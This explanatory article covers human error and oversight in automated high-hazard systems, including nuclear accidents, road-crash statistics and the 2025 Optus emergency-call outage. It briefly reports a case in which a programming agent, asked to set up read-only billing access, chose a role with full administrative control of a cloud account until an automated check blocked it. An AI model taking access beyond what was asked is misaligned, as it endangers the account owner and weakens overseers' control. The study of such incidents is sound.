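# Human error in high-hazard industries and how oversight should scale with automation

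## Human error, automation and oversight: the basic terms

A high-hazard industry is one in which a single failure can kill or injure many people, or cut off a service that lives depend on. Examples include nuclear power, aviation, hospitals, electricity grids and the telephone networks that carry emergency calls. Companies in these industries have automated much of their routine work, and the people who once ran the machinery by hand now mostly supervise it. After accidents and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not), investigators often find that a person chose a wrong setting, agreed to something dangerous or overlooked a warning. This is usually called human error, which means an action or omission by a person that departs from what that person intended or what the job required, whatever the cause.

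### Setting up, approving, watching

People do three different jobs around an automated system, and a mistake looks different in each.

A configuration error is a wrong setting, permission, limit or connection that a person gives a system before it acts. For example, a person who sets an alarm clock for seven in the evening instead of seven in the morning will oversleep, even though the clock works perfectly.

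A person may also have to approve what the system is about to do. An approval error is consent to an action, order or change that the person should have stopped. For example, a banking app shows a name and an amount, and the customer taps "confirm" without reading them and sends money to a stranger.

The person's remaining job is to watch the system and step in if it goes wrong. For example, a driver using cruise control lets her attention drift, sees the queue ahead too late and brakes hard. The cruise control held its speed as designed, and she was responsible for noticing the queue.

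Human oversight is the ability and duty of people to understand, check, limit and stop an automated system. It includes choosing the limits as well as approving and watching. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, point out that stepping in requires the understanding to recognise that something needs doing and the control to do it. Where an organisation supplies neither, the overseer is responsible for harm that he or she cannot prevent. Gaube and colleagues also distinguish oversight in the moment from slower kinds. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient is overseeing the system, and so is a developer who notices over many cases that its accuracy is slipping and retrains it.

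Engineers often describe these arrangements by where the person stands in relation to the machine's decisions. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, set out the options for power, water, transport and similar services:

- With a human in the loop, the system cannot take a high-impact action until a person approves it. They assign this to restoring service after a failure, where a wrong step could do major damage.
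- With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can interrupt, override or take back control. Their example is predictive maintenance, in which software works out which parts will need attention.
- With the human out of the loop, the system runs without routine intervention, inside limits and fallbacks that people fixed beforehand. Balancing the load on a power grid within milliseconds has to work this way, because no person can react in time.

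A further role is the human in command, who sets the goals, the safety limits and the thresholds for calling in a person. This role matters even when a system runs with nobody in its loop, because no one is then approving or watching its actions who could catch a mistake in the limits.

Many writers use "human in the loop" far more loosely. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use it to include people who give feedback or label data. When a system is said to have a human in the loop, it is therefore worth asking whether that person can stop an action before it happens.

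People also change how they oversee a system as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes this among users of Claude Code, the AI company's programming agent. (An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of its own actions, such as running commands.) Newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when needed. That interpretation seems fair, although the figures measure interruptions and not mistakes caught.

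Approvers are prone to approval fatigue, which means they check less carefully when they face many requests that are nearly always harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests to take a single action but reject 39% of its plans. The company suspects that many users approve requests by reflex. The approval rate alone would prove little, since most of the commands are probably safe. Users may also reject a plan simply because they prefer another design, and Anthropic published the numbers while announcing an automated replacement for the permission requests. Still, the gap between the two rates is what one would expect if people read plans more carefully than commands.

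People who monitor automated systems are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output or to miss what it fails to report. For example, a driver may follow the satnav down a closed road, or fail to check the blind spot because the warning light has not come on. Approvers are also prone to it when the system recommends what they are asked to approve.

### Capability, autonomy and authority

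The damage a mistake can do depends on the system as well as the person. Three properties of the system are easy to confuse. Capability is what it can do, autonomy is how long it acts without anyone asking it to stop, and authority is what its owners allow it to act on.

Programming agents show that people can give an AI system much less autonomy than it can handle. Anthropic cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that the model Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In actual use, the agent's median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one turn in a thousand ran beyond roughly 42 minutes. The company warns that the figures are not directly comparable, because METR's estimate measures task difficulty in human working time, while the turn lengths measure the machine's running time. It nevertheless concludes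 that people were giving the models less latitude than the models could handle.

Authority can increase suddenly while capability and autonomy stay the same. In the August announcement, Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the whole cloud account. Whoever received that role could have changed anything in the account, but an automated check blocked the step, so this was a near miss. If an employee had approved it, the record would correctly have shown both an approval error by a person and a bad choice by the agent.

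### Active errors and latent conditions

The standard way to combine two such descriptions comes from the psychologist James Reason. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) divides the causes of an accident into active failures and latent conditions. Active failures, also called active errors, are unsafe acts (slips, lapses, mistakes and broken procedures) by people in direct contact with the system. Their effects are immediate and usually short-lived. Latent conditions are faults in design, settings or organisation that go unnoticed until something triggers them. They result from decisions by designers, builders, managers and procedure writers, which may have been sensible at the time.

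A latent condition can make errors more likely, as understaffing, fatigue and time pressure do, or it can leave a lasting gap in the defences, such as an untrustworthy alarm or an unworkable procedure. Reason thinks prevention should concentrate on latent conditions, because the exact form of the next slip is hard to foresee, whereas such conditions can be found before anyone gets hurt.

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant on 28 March 1979 had both kinds of cause. A relief valve stuck open. The control room indicator showed the position of the switch that operated the valve, not of the valve itself, and no instrument directly measured the water level in the reactor core. Three alarms were sounding and more than 1,600 lights were blinking. The operators cut back the high-pressure injection of water, which they should have maintained. Meshkati (1991), in *Human Factors in Large-Scale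 Technological Systems’ Accidents*, treats that decision as one of the operators' most significant errors and the misleading panel as part of its cause. Their training also contributed, because it had prepared them for single faults but not for several at once. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, which he quotes, called inappropriate operator action "the major factor", but listed deficient training, unclear procedures, the design of the control room and a failure to learn from earlier incidents as contributing to that action.

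Latent conditions can also contribute to accidents in which the operators were at fault. At Chernobyl in 1986, the operators broke plant procedures and switched off one safety system after another, and Reason says plainly that they were wrong to do so. But Meshkati records that the plant had no physical controls to prevent them from running the reactor in its unstable range or with its safeguards disabled.

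Hazardous systems normally have several layers of defence, some engineered and some human. Reason compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm. An accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and the hazard passes through.

Several checks can all miss the same error more often than their individual miss rates suggest, as some invented numbers show. Suppose three people check every dangerous order in turn and each misses one in ten. If their misses are unrelated, all three miss the same order once in a thousand times. Now suppose instead that the checkers miss nothing on most nights, but one night in twenty is badly understaffed and each of them independently misses half the dangerous orders. All three then miss one dangerous order in eight on the bad nights, or one in 160 overall.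 Each checker now misses only one order in forty, four times better than before, but the three together do about six times worse because understaffing, a latent condition, weakens all their checks at the same time.

*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* classes Swiss cheese among the chain-of-events models and makes the broader point that the assumptions in any accident model shape the analysis and so influence the result. For example, an investigator using the Swiss cheese model will look for failed layers of defence, while one who starts from the operator's character will find fault with the operator.

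### Bainbridge's argument

Some latent conditions come from automation itself. Lisanne Bainbridge explained how in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge describes a designer who considers human operators unreliable and tries to eliminate them by automating everything that can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and nobody has chosen those tasks to suit a human being. The designer's own mistakes also remain in the plant.

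The operator now has to monitor the automatic system and take over, or call somebody more experienced, when it is not working. Taking over requires more skill than usual because the process is misbehaving, but skill fades without use. A practised operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments. One who has spent months watching a screen may overshoot and make the process oscillate, and will then find it hard to tell whether the plant or the correction is at fault. Knowledge of the plant also fades, since people recall best what they use often. The operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Operators of manual plants would come in fifteen to thirty minutes before a shift to get a feel for this, but a person summoned by an alarm does not have that time.

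Monitoring an automated plant is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments that found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Engineers therefore add alarms, but someone must then notice when an alarm has failed. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not ensure attention, because they can copy down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge also identifies a more fundamental reason that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". The computer is there because it decides faster than a person and weighs more variables, so the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

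The last step in her argument is that the more reliable the automation, the less often operators have to intervene and the less practice they get. The most successful automated systems may therefore need the most spending on training. Simulators help, but they can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. She also reports a worry that the first generation of supervisors, who had learned on manual plants, were relying on skills that their successors would never acquire.

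Setup errors fit the same pattern. People controlling a process by hand often see the result within seconds and correct their own slips. Bainbridge relays examples of people making the same kinds of slip when setting up automatic equipment, where they do not get that feedback.

She argues from earlier studies and industrial experience, gives no accident rates, and does not oppose automation. Some of the evidence she cites favours automation. In one pair of results, people did better by hand when controlling a single loop but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. She recommends manual control during every shift, regular simulator practice, and automatic shutdown wherever shutting down is simple and cheap. For failures that unfold within seconds, she does not rely on a human backup at all. Such a plant needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one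 and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents. Users must supervise an agent while trying to get a job done, and the agent produces plans, commands and text faster than anyone can read them. They argue that long use also weakens the critical skills that supervision needs. This is a position paper, and some of the evidence for the loss of skills is early or self-reported.

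### Two claims to test

Two claims draw on these ideas, and accident records can count for or against each of them.

As a system becomes more capable, its human overseers must become better able to understand, check, limit and stop it. Otherwise, mistakes do more harm and are harder to catch.

The other is that a focus on human error can understate the risk from the system. An account that stops at the person who chose the setting or clicked "approve" may miss a fault in the design, the organisation or the machine's behaviour, and that fault will remain after the company has retrained or dismissed the person.

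## The claim that human error causes most accidents

Writers on safety often state that human error causes most accidents, usually citing a figure between 70% and 94%. Jens Rasmussen (1999), a Danish researcher on human error and industrial safety, put the usual range for industrial accidents at 70–80%. He added that analysts typically find the "root cause" in a mistake by someone close to the event, such as a pilot, a process operator or a train driver. Based on these percentages, employers retrain workers, and promoters of automated cars argue that replacing the driver would remove nearly all crashes. Whether the percentages justify either depends on how analysts decided what to count as the cause of each accident.

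### The industrial figures

The oldest figure comes from H. W. Heinrich, whose textbook *Industrial Accident Prevention* went through four editions between 1931 and 1959. Heinrich attributed 88% of industrial accidents to unsafe acts by people and 10% to unsafe mechanical or physical conditions, and called the remaining 2% unpreventable. Nobody can now check his work. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, looked for the underlying research but could not find it. He also asked Dan Petersen, co-author of a fifth edition, who said he and his colleague had to rely entirely on the earlier editions.

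The procedure Heinrich described largely explains why he attributed most accidents to unsafe acts. He advised analysts to stop at "the first proximate and most easily prevented cause". The first cause they find when working back from an injury is usually something the injured person did, and the easiest remedy is usually to tell workers to behave differently. An analyst who follows this advice will probably find unsafe acts behind most accidents in almost any factory.

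Heinrich is also said to have reclassified some of his records. TapRooT's *Where Does the Accident Pyramid Come From?* repeats a claim from a defunct web page that 73% of the accidents were originally attributed to unsafe acts, and that Heinrich moved another 15% into that category from unsafe conditions. This claim is third-hand and may be wrong.

A study of 91,773 cases reported in Pennsylvania in 1953, which Manuele quotes from a safety manual, allowed an accident to have more than one cause. It attributed 92% of nonfatal injuries and 94% of fatal ones to hazardous mechanical or physical conditions. Its figure for unsafe acts was 93%. Someone could therefore cite a figure above 90% from the same data to blame either the machinery or the workers.

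Manuele prefers a rule associated with the quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming, that 85% of the problems in an operation lie in the system and 15% with the worker. He reports reaching a comparable conclusion after reviewing more than 1,700 incident reports. His advice to improve the work system may well be right, but the 85–15 split is no more reliable a measurement than the 88–10–2 split.

Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* quotes a defender of Heinrich, who says that Heinrich never meant the numbers as statistics and that a worker who acts unsafely may have had poor training or improper tools. Heinrich's eighth axiom does make management responsible for preventing accidents. This is a reasonable defence of Heinrich, but it doesn't justify quoting the 88% as a finding.

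In a later study, *Human Errors in Fatal and Serious Occupational Accidents in Finland*, Salminen and Tallberg (1996) classified 178 fatal and 99 serious accidents and attributed 84–94% of them mainly to human error. They sorted the errors using Rasmussen's scheme and found that skill-based errors, which are slips in practised actions, were the most common. Next came rule-based errors, in which a person applies the wrong rule to a situation, and then knowledge-based errors, in which a person reasons wrongly about something unfamiliar.

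The word "mainly" requires a judgement about which of several causes weighed most. Salminen, Saari and colleagues (1991), in *Vakaviin työtapaturmiin vaikuttavat organisatoriset tekijät* (roughly, organisational factors in severe accidents), had already examined workplace strain, company size and subcontracting in 99 severe accidents in southern Finland. The matching number is evidence, but not proof, that these were the same accidents as in the later paper. If they were, the researchers were studying organisational influences on accidents that the later paper attributed mostly to human error.

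### The 94% figure for road crashes

The best-known figure concerns American roads and comes from *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015), published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Between July 2005 and December 2007, investigators went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes involving light vehicles, which the agency weighted to represent about 2,189,000 crashes nationwide. *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (Mueller, 2022) lists the conditions for inclusion: the crash happened between 6 a.m. and midnight, someone called the emergency medical services, and at least one vehicle needed towing. The last two conditions excluded minor bumps.

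For each crash, the investigators first identified the critical event that led to the first impact, such as a car leaving the road. They then recorded a "critical reason" for that event, which NHTSA defines as its immediate reason and "often the last failure in the causal chain". They normally recorded only one per crash, and assigned it to a driver in 94% of crashes (±2.2 points), to a vehicle in 2% and to the environment in 2%. In the rest, the reason was unknown. Alongside the definition, NHTSA warns that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" and does not assign fault.

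The definition favours blaming the driver, who is nearly always among the last to act before a crash, whereas the engineer who laid out a dangerous bend did so years earlier. NHTSA estimated that road design was the critical reason in only about 1,000 of the 2,189,000 crashes, or fewer than one in 2,000. That can't be a fair measure of how much road design matters. The 2% attributed to vehicles is also doubtful, because the investigators looked at them only from the outside. They could spot bald tyres but would have missed many internal faults.

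Mueller reproduces one case from the survey in full. On a rainy morning, a woman was driving down a curving rural road at close to the 40 mph limit. The car ran into about 6 mm of standing water, aquaplaned across the opposite lane and hit a utility pole, and she was seriously hurt. The rear tyres had no tread left. The investigators coded the tyres as the critical reason, so this crash is among the 2% assigned to vehicles. They listed driving too fast for the conditions and the wet road only as associated factors. The one-reason rule understates the human part in this case, because the driver's speed contributed and somebody had kept the car on the road with bald tyres.

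Many people quote the 94% without NHTSA's warning. *Accident Statistics on Driver Error*, a critique of the figure by the consultant Green, quotes a passage on the benefits of automated vehicles from NHTSA's own website, which said that "94% of serious crashes are due to human error". A Maine resident claimed in testimony to the state legislature that drivers cause 94% of accidents and mechanical failure only 2%, and a copy of NHTSA's paper was filed with the testimony. He used the figures to question the value of vehicle safety inspections, although the investigators had not inspected the vehicles in detail.

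A 1979 American study reported that driver error contributed to 92.6% of accidents. According to Green, a co-author named Shinar later complained that people cite the study for the wrong reason. Shinar said it had identified cases where different behaviour would have prevented the accident, but had never claimed that the behaviour was the cause. By most people's standards, such behaviour is *a* cause, but the same accident may have had several others, and changing any of them might also have prevented it.

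### How many crashes automated cars would avoid

If the 94% meant that drivers alone caused those crashes, replacing drivers with faultless machines would prevent about 94% of crashes. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, estimated that it would prevent about a third.

Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020), in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, returned to the case files of the NHTSA survey. This time they recorded all the driver-related factors in each crash, in five groups:

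- failing to notice a hazard;
- wrongly predicting what other road users would do;
- bad planning or decisions, such as speeding;
- poor control of the vehicle;
- incapacity through drink, drugs, illness or sleep.

They then imagined cars that see better than people and never become incapacitated, but otherwise make the same errors as human drivers. Such cars would avoid the 23% of crashes in which failures to notice were the only driver-related factor, and the 10% that involved an incapacitated driver. The other 67% could still happen. Planning and decision factors were present in 41% of all crashes, poor control in 23% and wrong predictions in 17%. These figures overlap because a crash can have several factors. For example, a crash in which the driver was distracted and speeding stays in the 67%, since a car that noticed the hazard at once might still have been going too fast to stop.

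NHTSA's 94% is the share of crashes in which the last recorded failure was a driver's. The IIHS estimate is much lower because it includes only the crashes that cars would prevent by eliminating just two of the five kinds of driver failure.

It is not a forecast either. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) explicitly assumes that every vehicle on the road drives itself, the sensors work perfectly and the systems never malfunction, which makes automated cars look safer than they might be. It also assumes that they would speed and take chances as often as people do, which makes them look less safe. A car that kept to a safe speed would presumably avoid many of the crashes that involved speeding, which were 23% of the total.

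Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a consortium of self-driving companies and researchers, objected that the study was wrong to limit what automated cars could prevent, as Slashdot's *Self-Driving Cars Would Only Prevent a Third of America's Crashes, Study Finds* reported. The two sides may disagree less than it seems, since IIHS also expects a larger benefit if designers put safety ahead of passengers' wish to arrive quickly. The measured crash rates of working robotaxis, such as Waymo's, are better evidence of what automated cars can prevent than past crashes by human drivers.

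### Where an investigation stops

An investigator can trace an accident back almost indefinitely, from the operator's slip to the confusing control panel, and then to the budget and the managers who set it. In earlier work, Rasmussen argued that investigators end this search by a stopping rule, which is usually practical and seldom written down. They stop when the evidence runs out, when they reach a familiar kind of event that seems to explain what followed, or when they find something they know how to fix. An investigator who has to allocate blame will also stop at a different point from one who wants to redesign the plant.

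An operator's mistake is a natural place to stop under such a rule. Mistakes are familiar, and retraining is a remedy every company knows how to provide. Tracing the causes further is also hard, because there is seldom good evidence of what the operator was thinking.

Manuele describes a worker who died after entering an enclosed area without first doing the toxic gas test that the procedure required. If the investigation ends there, the cause is a broken rule. But the gas alarms had been deteriorating for years, and an internal auditor had recommended replacing them. Management declined and cut the maintenance staff by a third. Supervisors let employees enter without testing. On the day of the accident, both the detection system and the alarm failed. Manuele counts the worker's violation as a contributing factor, but not the principal one.

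The effect on statistics is easy to see with ten invented accidents at one plant.

| Accidents | What went wrong, latest failure first |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | An operator pressed the wrong button; the panel was confusing; the company had left the shift short of staff |
| 5 to 8 | An operator skipped a check; supervisors had tolerated this for months |
| 9 and 10 | A worn part broke; the company had postponed replacing it |

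Suppose an analyst assigns each accident one cause, the last failure before it. Operators made the last failure in eight of the ten accidents, so human error "causes" 80% of them. A second analyst counts all 24 failures in the table (twelve in the first group, eight in the second and four in the third). Eight are operator errors, so human error makes up 33% of the causes. The analysts agree on every fact, and neither has made a mistake.

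A third person could note that the company or its supervisors failed in some way in all ten accidents, and say that poor management is involved in 100% of them. If every failure in the table was necessary to its accident, flawless operators would have prevented eight accidents and flawless management all ten. Such shares can add up to far more than 100%, as they did in Pennsylvania, so a high figure for human error does not mean that the figures for other causes are low.

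Some researchers go further and doubt that "human error" is a useful category for counting. David Woods and his colleagues, who study how people work with complex machines, regard it as a label that people attach once they know the outcome. A shortcut that is called an error after an accident might have passed for good judgement if nothing had gone wrong. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, distinguishes an old view of human error from a new one. As Green summarises them, the old view is that a system is safe until people spoil it, and the new view is that error results from circumstances and system design. Nancy Leveson, a system safety engineer, similarly treats operators' behaviour as a product of their working environment.

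These writers are right that the label "human error" explains little by itself, but an error that results from bad design can still be a cause of the accident. Their reasoning also applies to managers and designers, who have budgets, deadlines and bosses of their own, so an investigator who accepts it must still decide where to stop tracing causes. Green accepts that the old view probably suits some road accidents better.

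### Two counts that go further back

In *On the Prevalence of Organizational Factors in Recent U.S. Transportation Accidents*, Holloway and Johnson tested whether investigators stop at the first person they can blame. They examined 114 major accident reports that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) adopted between 1996 and 2004: 30 on aviation, 28 on rail, 21 on highways, 16 on shipping, 11 on pipelines and 8 on hazardous materials. Each author separately listed and categorized every probable cause and contributing factor in the Board's conclusions.

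Individuals (operators and maintenance workers) accounted for 31% of the causes on one author's count and 32% on the other's. Organisations (companies and regulators) accounted for 50% and 49%. Individual causes appeared in 59% and 67% of the reports, and organisational causes in 77% and 83%. Only 16 reports on one count and 15 on the other cited individuals but no organisation, while 40 and 33 cited organisations but no individuals. Aviation was a partial exception, since slightly more of its reports cited individuals than organisations.

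The highway reports provide a real version of the invented example. Human error made up 31–34% of all the causes identified in them, yet it appeared in 67–71% of the reports. In one, a coach ran off Interstate 90 at Victor, New York, in 2002 after the driver fell asleep. The Board named the driver falling asleep as the probable cause and listed the contributing factors as a second driver who did nothing, poor oversight by the coach company and by its parent company, and the lack of passenger restraints. The accident is entirely human error if only the probable cause is counted, but individuals account for just two of the five factors overall.

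Holloway and Johnson conclude that the usual complaint about investigators is false for the NTSB's major investigations. They don't extend this conclusion to the Board's shorter accident briefs, which they excluded and where an investigation may well end sooner. The way they classified cases mostly worked against their conclusion, because they put doubtful cases under human error and counted all maintenance faults as individual.

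Green cites a 2009 study by Holden, which found that the NTSB had attributed causation to a human in 26 of the 27 investigations examined. That is a much higher rate than Holloway and Johnson found, but the two results conflict less than they appear to, because a report that cites a pilot may also cite the airline.

In nuclear power, analysts have calculated how much risk human errors added to operating events. *Review of Findings for Human Performance Contribution to Risk in Operating Events* (NUREG/CR-6753) covered 48 serious events, nearly all from 1992 to 1997. A national laboratory in Idaho carried out the study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which published it in 2002. The team found no human contribution to 11 of the events. They examined the other 37 in detail and were able to run 23 of these through computer models of the plants.

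The models gave the probability of damage to the reactor core before the event and again with the event's failures included. The difference is the risk that the event added. The team then calculated how much of that added risk came from failures with a human cause. Suppose the probability rose from 1 in 100,000 to 11 in 100,000, and the human-caused failures alone would have raised it to 9 in 100,000. Human error would then account for 8 in 100,000 of the total increase of 10 in 100,000, or 80%.

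On average, the team put the human contribution at 62% of the added risk. But their table lists 100% for 19 of the 23 events they modelled and 82%, 80%, 48% and 10% for the other four, an average of about 92%. The 62% most likely also includes the 11 events with no human contribution, each counted as zero, since the average over all 34 is 62%. Including those events lowers the average by 30 points.

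The team also used broad criteria for human error. They asked five questions about each failed component, including whether poor maintenance had made the failure more likely and whether the company had been slow to correct a known design fault. If any answer was yes, they counted the failure as 100% human. They also acknowledge that they chose events in which human performance was likely to be noteworthy, which skews the results towards human causes. The 62% is therefore a poor estimate of the human share of nuclear risk in general.

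Of the 270 human errors identified in the 37 events, 220 were latent, meaning they were made before the event, and 50 were active. Errors in design or design changes appeared in 81% of the events, maintenance errors in 76%, and errors in operating the plant in 54%.

The event that added the most risk happened at the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas in January 1996, when ice at the cooling-water intake threatened the plant's main source of cooling. The estimated probability of core damage reached about 1 in 190, many thousands of times the normal figure. A line meant to warm the intake was badly designed, staff did not understand the conditions that produce such ice, and the company had not acted on industry notices. During the event, staff declared equipment fit for use without an engineering evaluation.

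Holloway and Johnson would probably have classified many of these latent errors under companies or equipment design. Depending on how they define human error, people can therefore cite Wolf Creek as proof that either human error or organisations dominate nuclear risk.

### The case for keeping the figures

People's actions still matter. Green, who calls the 94% a myth, thinks that drivers cause many and perhaps most road accidents. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Human factors in accident modelling* says that errors contribute to about two-thirds of fatal accidents at work, and argues that some types of error are predictable. Designers can prepare for predictable errors, whether or not they are the only cause of an accident.

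The breakdown of errors is more useful than the total for choosing how to prevent accidents. Of the crashes that NHTSA attributed to drivers, 41% involved a failure to recognise a hazard, for example through inattention, and 33% involved a bad decision, such as driving too fast. Automatic braking might help with inattention, but deliberate speeding needs a different remedy. Mueller and colleagues used their categories this way when they told designers of automated cars that good sensors would not be enough. Most errors in the Finnish accidents were slips in practised actions, which supports using guards and better layouts, because people who already know the job have less to gain from more instruction.

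The nuclear figures point to maintenance, design reviews and known but unfixed faults. In 41% of the 37 events, the plant's owner had failed to respond to earlier warnings, such as a worsening trend or an industry notice. A company that read only the 62% figure might spend its money retraining control-room staff, although most of the errors occurred before the events began.

Counts of human error also leave out what people do right. The nuclear study gave the crews no credit for reducing risk, as its authors say, yet in every event they analysed, the operating crew brought the plant back to safety. A plant that replaced its operators with automation because of their errors would need another way to recover from such events.

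## Wrong settings in emergency-call networks and power grids

Most of the human errors in the nuclear study were made before the event, when someone designed, repaired or adjusted equipment. A telephone outage in Australia shows how such an error gets past the people who should stop it. On 18 September 2025, about three-quarters of emergency calls through one part of the Optus mobile network failed over almost 14 hours. Optus is the country's second-largest telecommunications company. The fault affected callers in South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and the far west of New South Wales. It began while engineers were preparing a routine upgrade to a firewall, a device that filters network traffic.

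The Optus board commissioned an independent review from Kerry Schott, a former director of Australia's national broadband company, and published it that December. She counted at least ten mistakes by Optus and its contractor Nokia. The trade newsletter CommsDay set out her chronology in articles that TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications association, republished.

### How the change went ahead

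Optus had asked Nokia to upgrade eighteen firewalls, and the first fifteen upgrades succeeded, according to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a blog post about the review. The sixteenth firewall, at the Regency Park exchange in South Australia, was of a type that engineers can normally upgrade without isolating it from the network. Engineers had already done six upgrades of that type in the programme, the latest on 4 September, without isolating the firewall.

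Preparation began on 5 August, and some network engineers missed planning meetings in early September. After a remote briefing on 8 September, an Optus engineer assumed this firewall needed isolating, checked with a colleague and approved the approach on 15 September. Schott attributes the decision to a wish "to err on the side of caution".

Isolating the firewall meant locking a gateway that carried voice calls. Optus explained in a submission to a parliamentary inquiry that a locked gateway accepts no new calls, so engineers have to redirect the traffic before locking it (iTnews, *Optus fast-tracks network operations insourcing from Nokia*). But in its change request, Optus told Nokia to lock the gateway without clearly telling it to redirect the traffic.

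On 17 September, Nokia staff chose a written procedure from 2022 for the job. It left out the redirection, although engineers had used a newer procedure at the same exchange weeks earlier. Three colleagues reviewed the choice, but none noticed the omission. Nokia checked with Optus that it should lock the gateway and gave notice that work would start that night, but Optus did not reply.

Nokia had also classified the change as both urgent and "no impact", a combination that Schott considered unjustified. Because of these labels, the change skipped a deeper engineering review and never went before the senior board that examines risky changes.

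Engineers locked the gateway shortly after midnight on 18 September as a precaution before a firewall upgrade due the following night, and the lock caused the outage. The review could not establish why they had split the work over two nights. If they had done it all in one night, the gateway would have been locked for about six hours.

### Why the emergency calls did not recover

Ordinary calls failed only briefly, because phones registered again through other gateways. Each emergency call needs a new registration, and the phone must determine whether to try another gateway, another company's network or another radio technology. A phone that cannot reach its own network is supposed to connect an emergency call through any available network, which engineers call camping on, but most of the phones that needed to do this failed to.

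One likely reason was a timer that controls how long a phone keeps trying to connect an emergency call before looking for an alternative. Optus had cut the timer from 600 seconds to 10, which probably made this outage worse. Other Australian networks used between 150 and 600 seconds. Optus made the change after the regulator raised concerns that some Google Pixel phones could not reach the emergency number again after a failed call.

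The timer is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Among phones of the same model, some succeeded and others failed, and some phones kept searching for 3G networks that Australian companies had already shut down. Even successful calls often took 40 to 60 seconds to connect, and Schott doubted that people in an emergency would wait that long on a silent line. Optus chief executive Stephen Rue later told senators that phones normally "camp on" to another network when their own is completely down. In this outage the Optus network was only partly down, so some phones kept searching for it first (TelSoc, 2026).

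Callers made 605 attempts to reach the emergency number. Of these, 455 failed and 150 connected, 66 through another company's network and 84 by another route within Optus. Earlier counts differed. A government situation report of 24 September, in the Department of Infrastructure's *FOI 26-187*, listed 624 affected calls.

Early reports linked four deaths to the outage, but police later told Optus that only two were linked, according to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*. That link does not prove that either person would have survived if the call had connected.

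### Thirteen hours of missed warnings

The first alert came within minutes of the lock. Nokia staff correctly assumed that the planned work had caused it, but they also assumed it was harmless. A second alert came about half an hour later. Optus opened an incident and asked Nokia whether the firewall work was responsible, but nobody investigated further. Engineers then ran the standard post-change checks and overlooked a rising rate of failed calls.

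Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid a failure confined to certain states. Telstra, which answers emergency calls for the whole country, did not notice the failure either. Telstra explained, in evidence reported in iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*, that 66 extra calls from other networks, spread over 14 hours and several states, were too few to stand out. It also saw no clear drop in emergency calls from Optus.

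Between 10:13 a.m. and 2:11 p.m., five customers told Optus that they could not reach the emergency number, and one asked for advice about buying a new phone. The call-centre staff were following a script about immediate danger and did not pass on any of these reports. Optus made test calls only after the South Australian ambulance service notified it at 1:31 p.m. It declared a major incident at 1:51 p.m. and told Nokia to unlock the gateway at 2:20 p.m. Emergency calls worked again within minutes.

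### The ten mistakes

The table below sorts the ten mistakes, as Surfing Complexity paraphrases them, by the job that each person was doing.

| Mistake | Kind |
|---|---|
| 1. Some engineers missed meetings to assess the effect of the work | Missed check before approval |
| 2. The plan did not clearly include redirecting the traffic | Configuration error |
| 3. Nokia chose the wrong procedure | Configuration error |
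| 4. Three reviewers did not see that a step was missing | Approval error |
| 5. Nokia labelled the change "urgent" and "no impact" | Configuration error |
| 6. The equipment inventory listed the firewall as low risk | Configuration error |
| 7. An engineer carried out the wrong procedure | Configuration error |
| 8. Staff at both companies did not investigate the alerts | Failure to notice |
| 9. Engineers overlooked the rising failure rate in their checks | Failure to notice |
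| 10. Optus monitored emergency calls only nationally | Configuration error |

Some of these labels are debatable. The three reviewers also failed to notice something, but their job was to give or withhold consent. The fifth and sixth mistakes were wrong settings in the approval process rather than in the telephone network, and the tenth was a wrong setting in the monitoring. The ten mistakes are also not independent. The seventh mostly repeats the third, because the engineer correctly followed the procedure that colleagues had chosen and approved. The list does not include the 10-second timer or the call-centre script.

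Schott attributed the mistakes to "a lack of care about a critical service" and poor discipline in following procedure. Surfing Complexity objects that this barely explains why sensible people made these choices. Engineers often see harmless alerts during maintenance, for example, so it matters whether these alerts looked different. The review also does not explain why Nokia picked the 2022 procedure or how the reviewers missed the problem. Without those answers, Optus cannot be confident that more careful staff would choose correctly next time.

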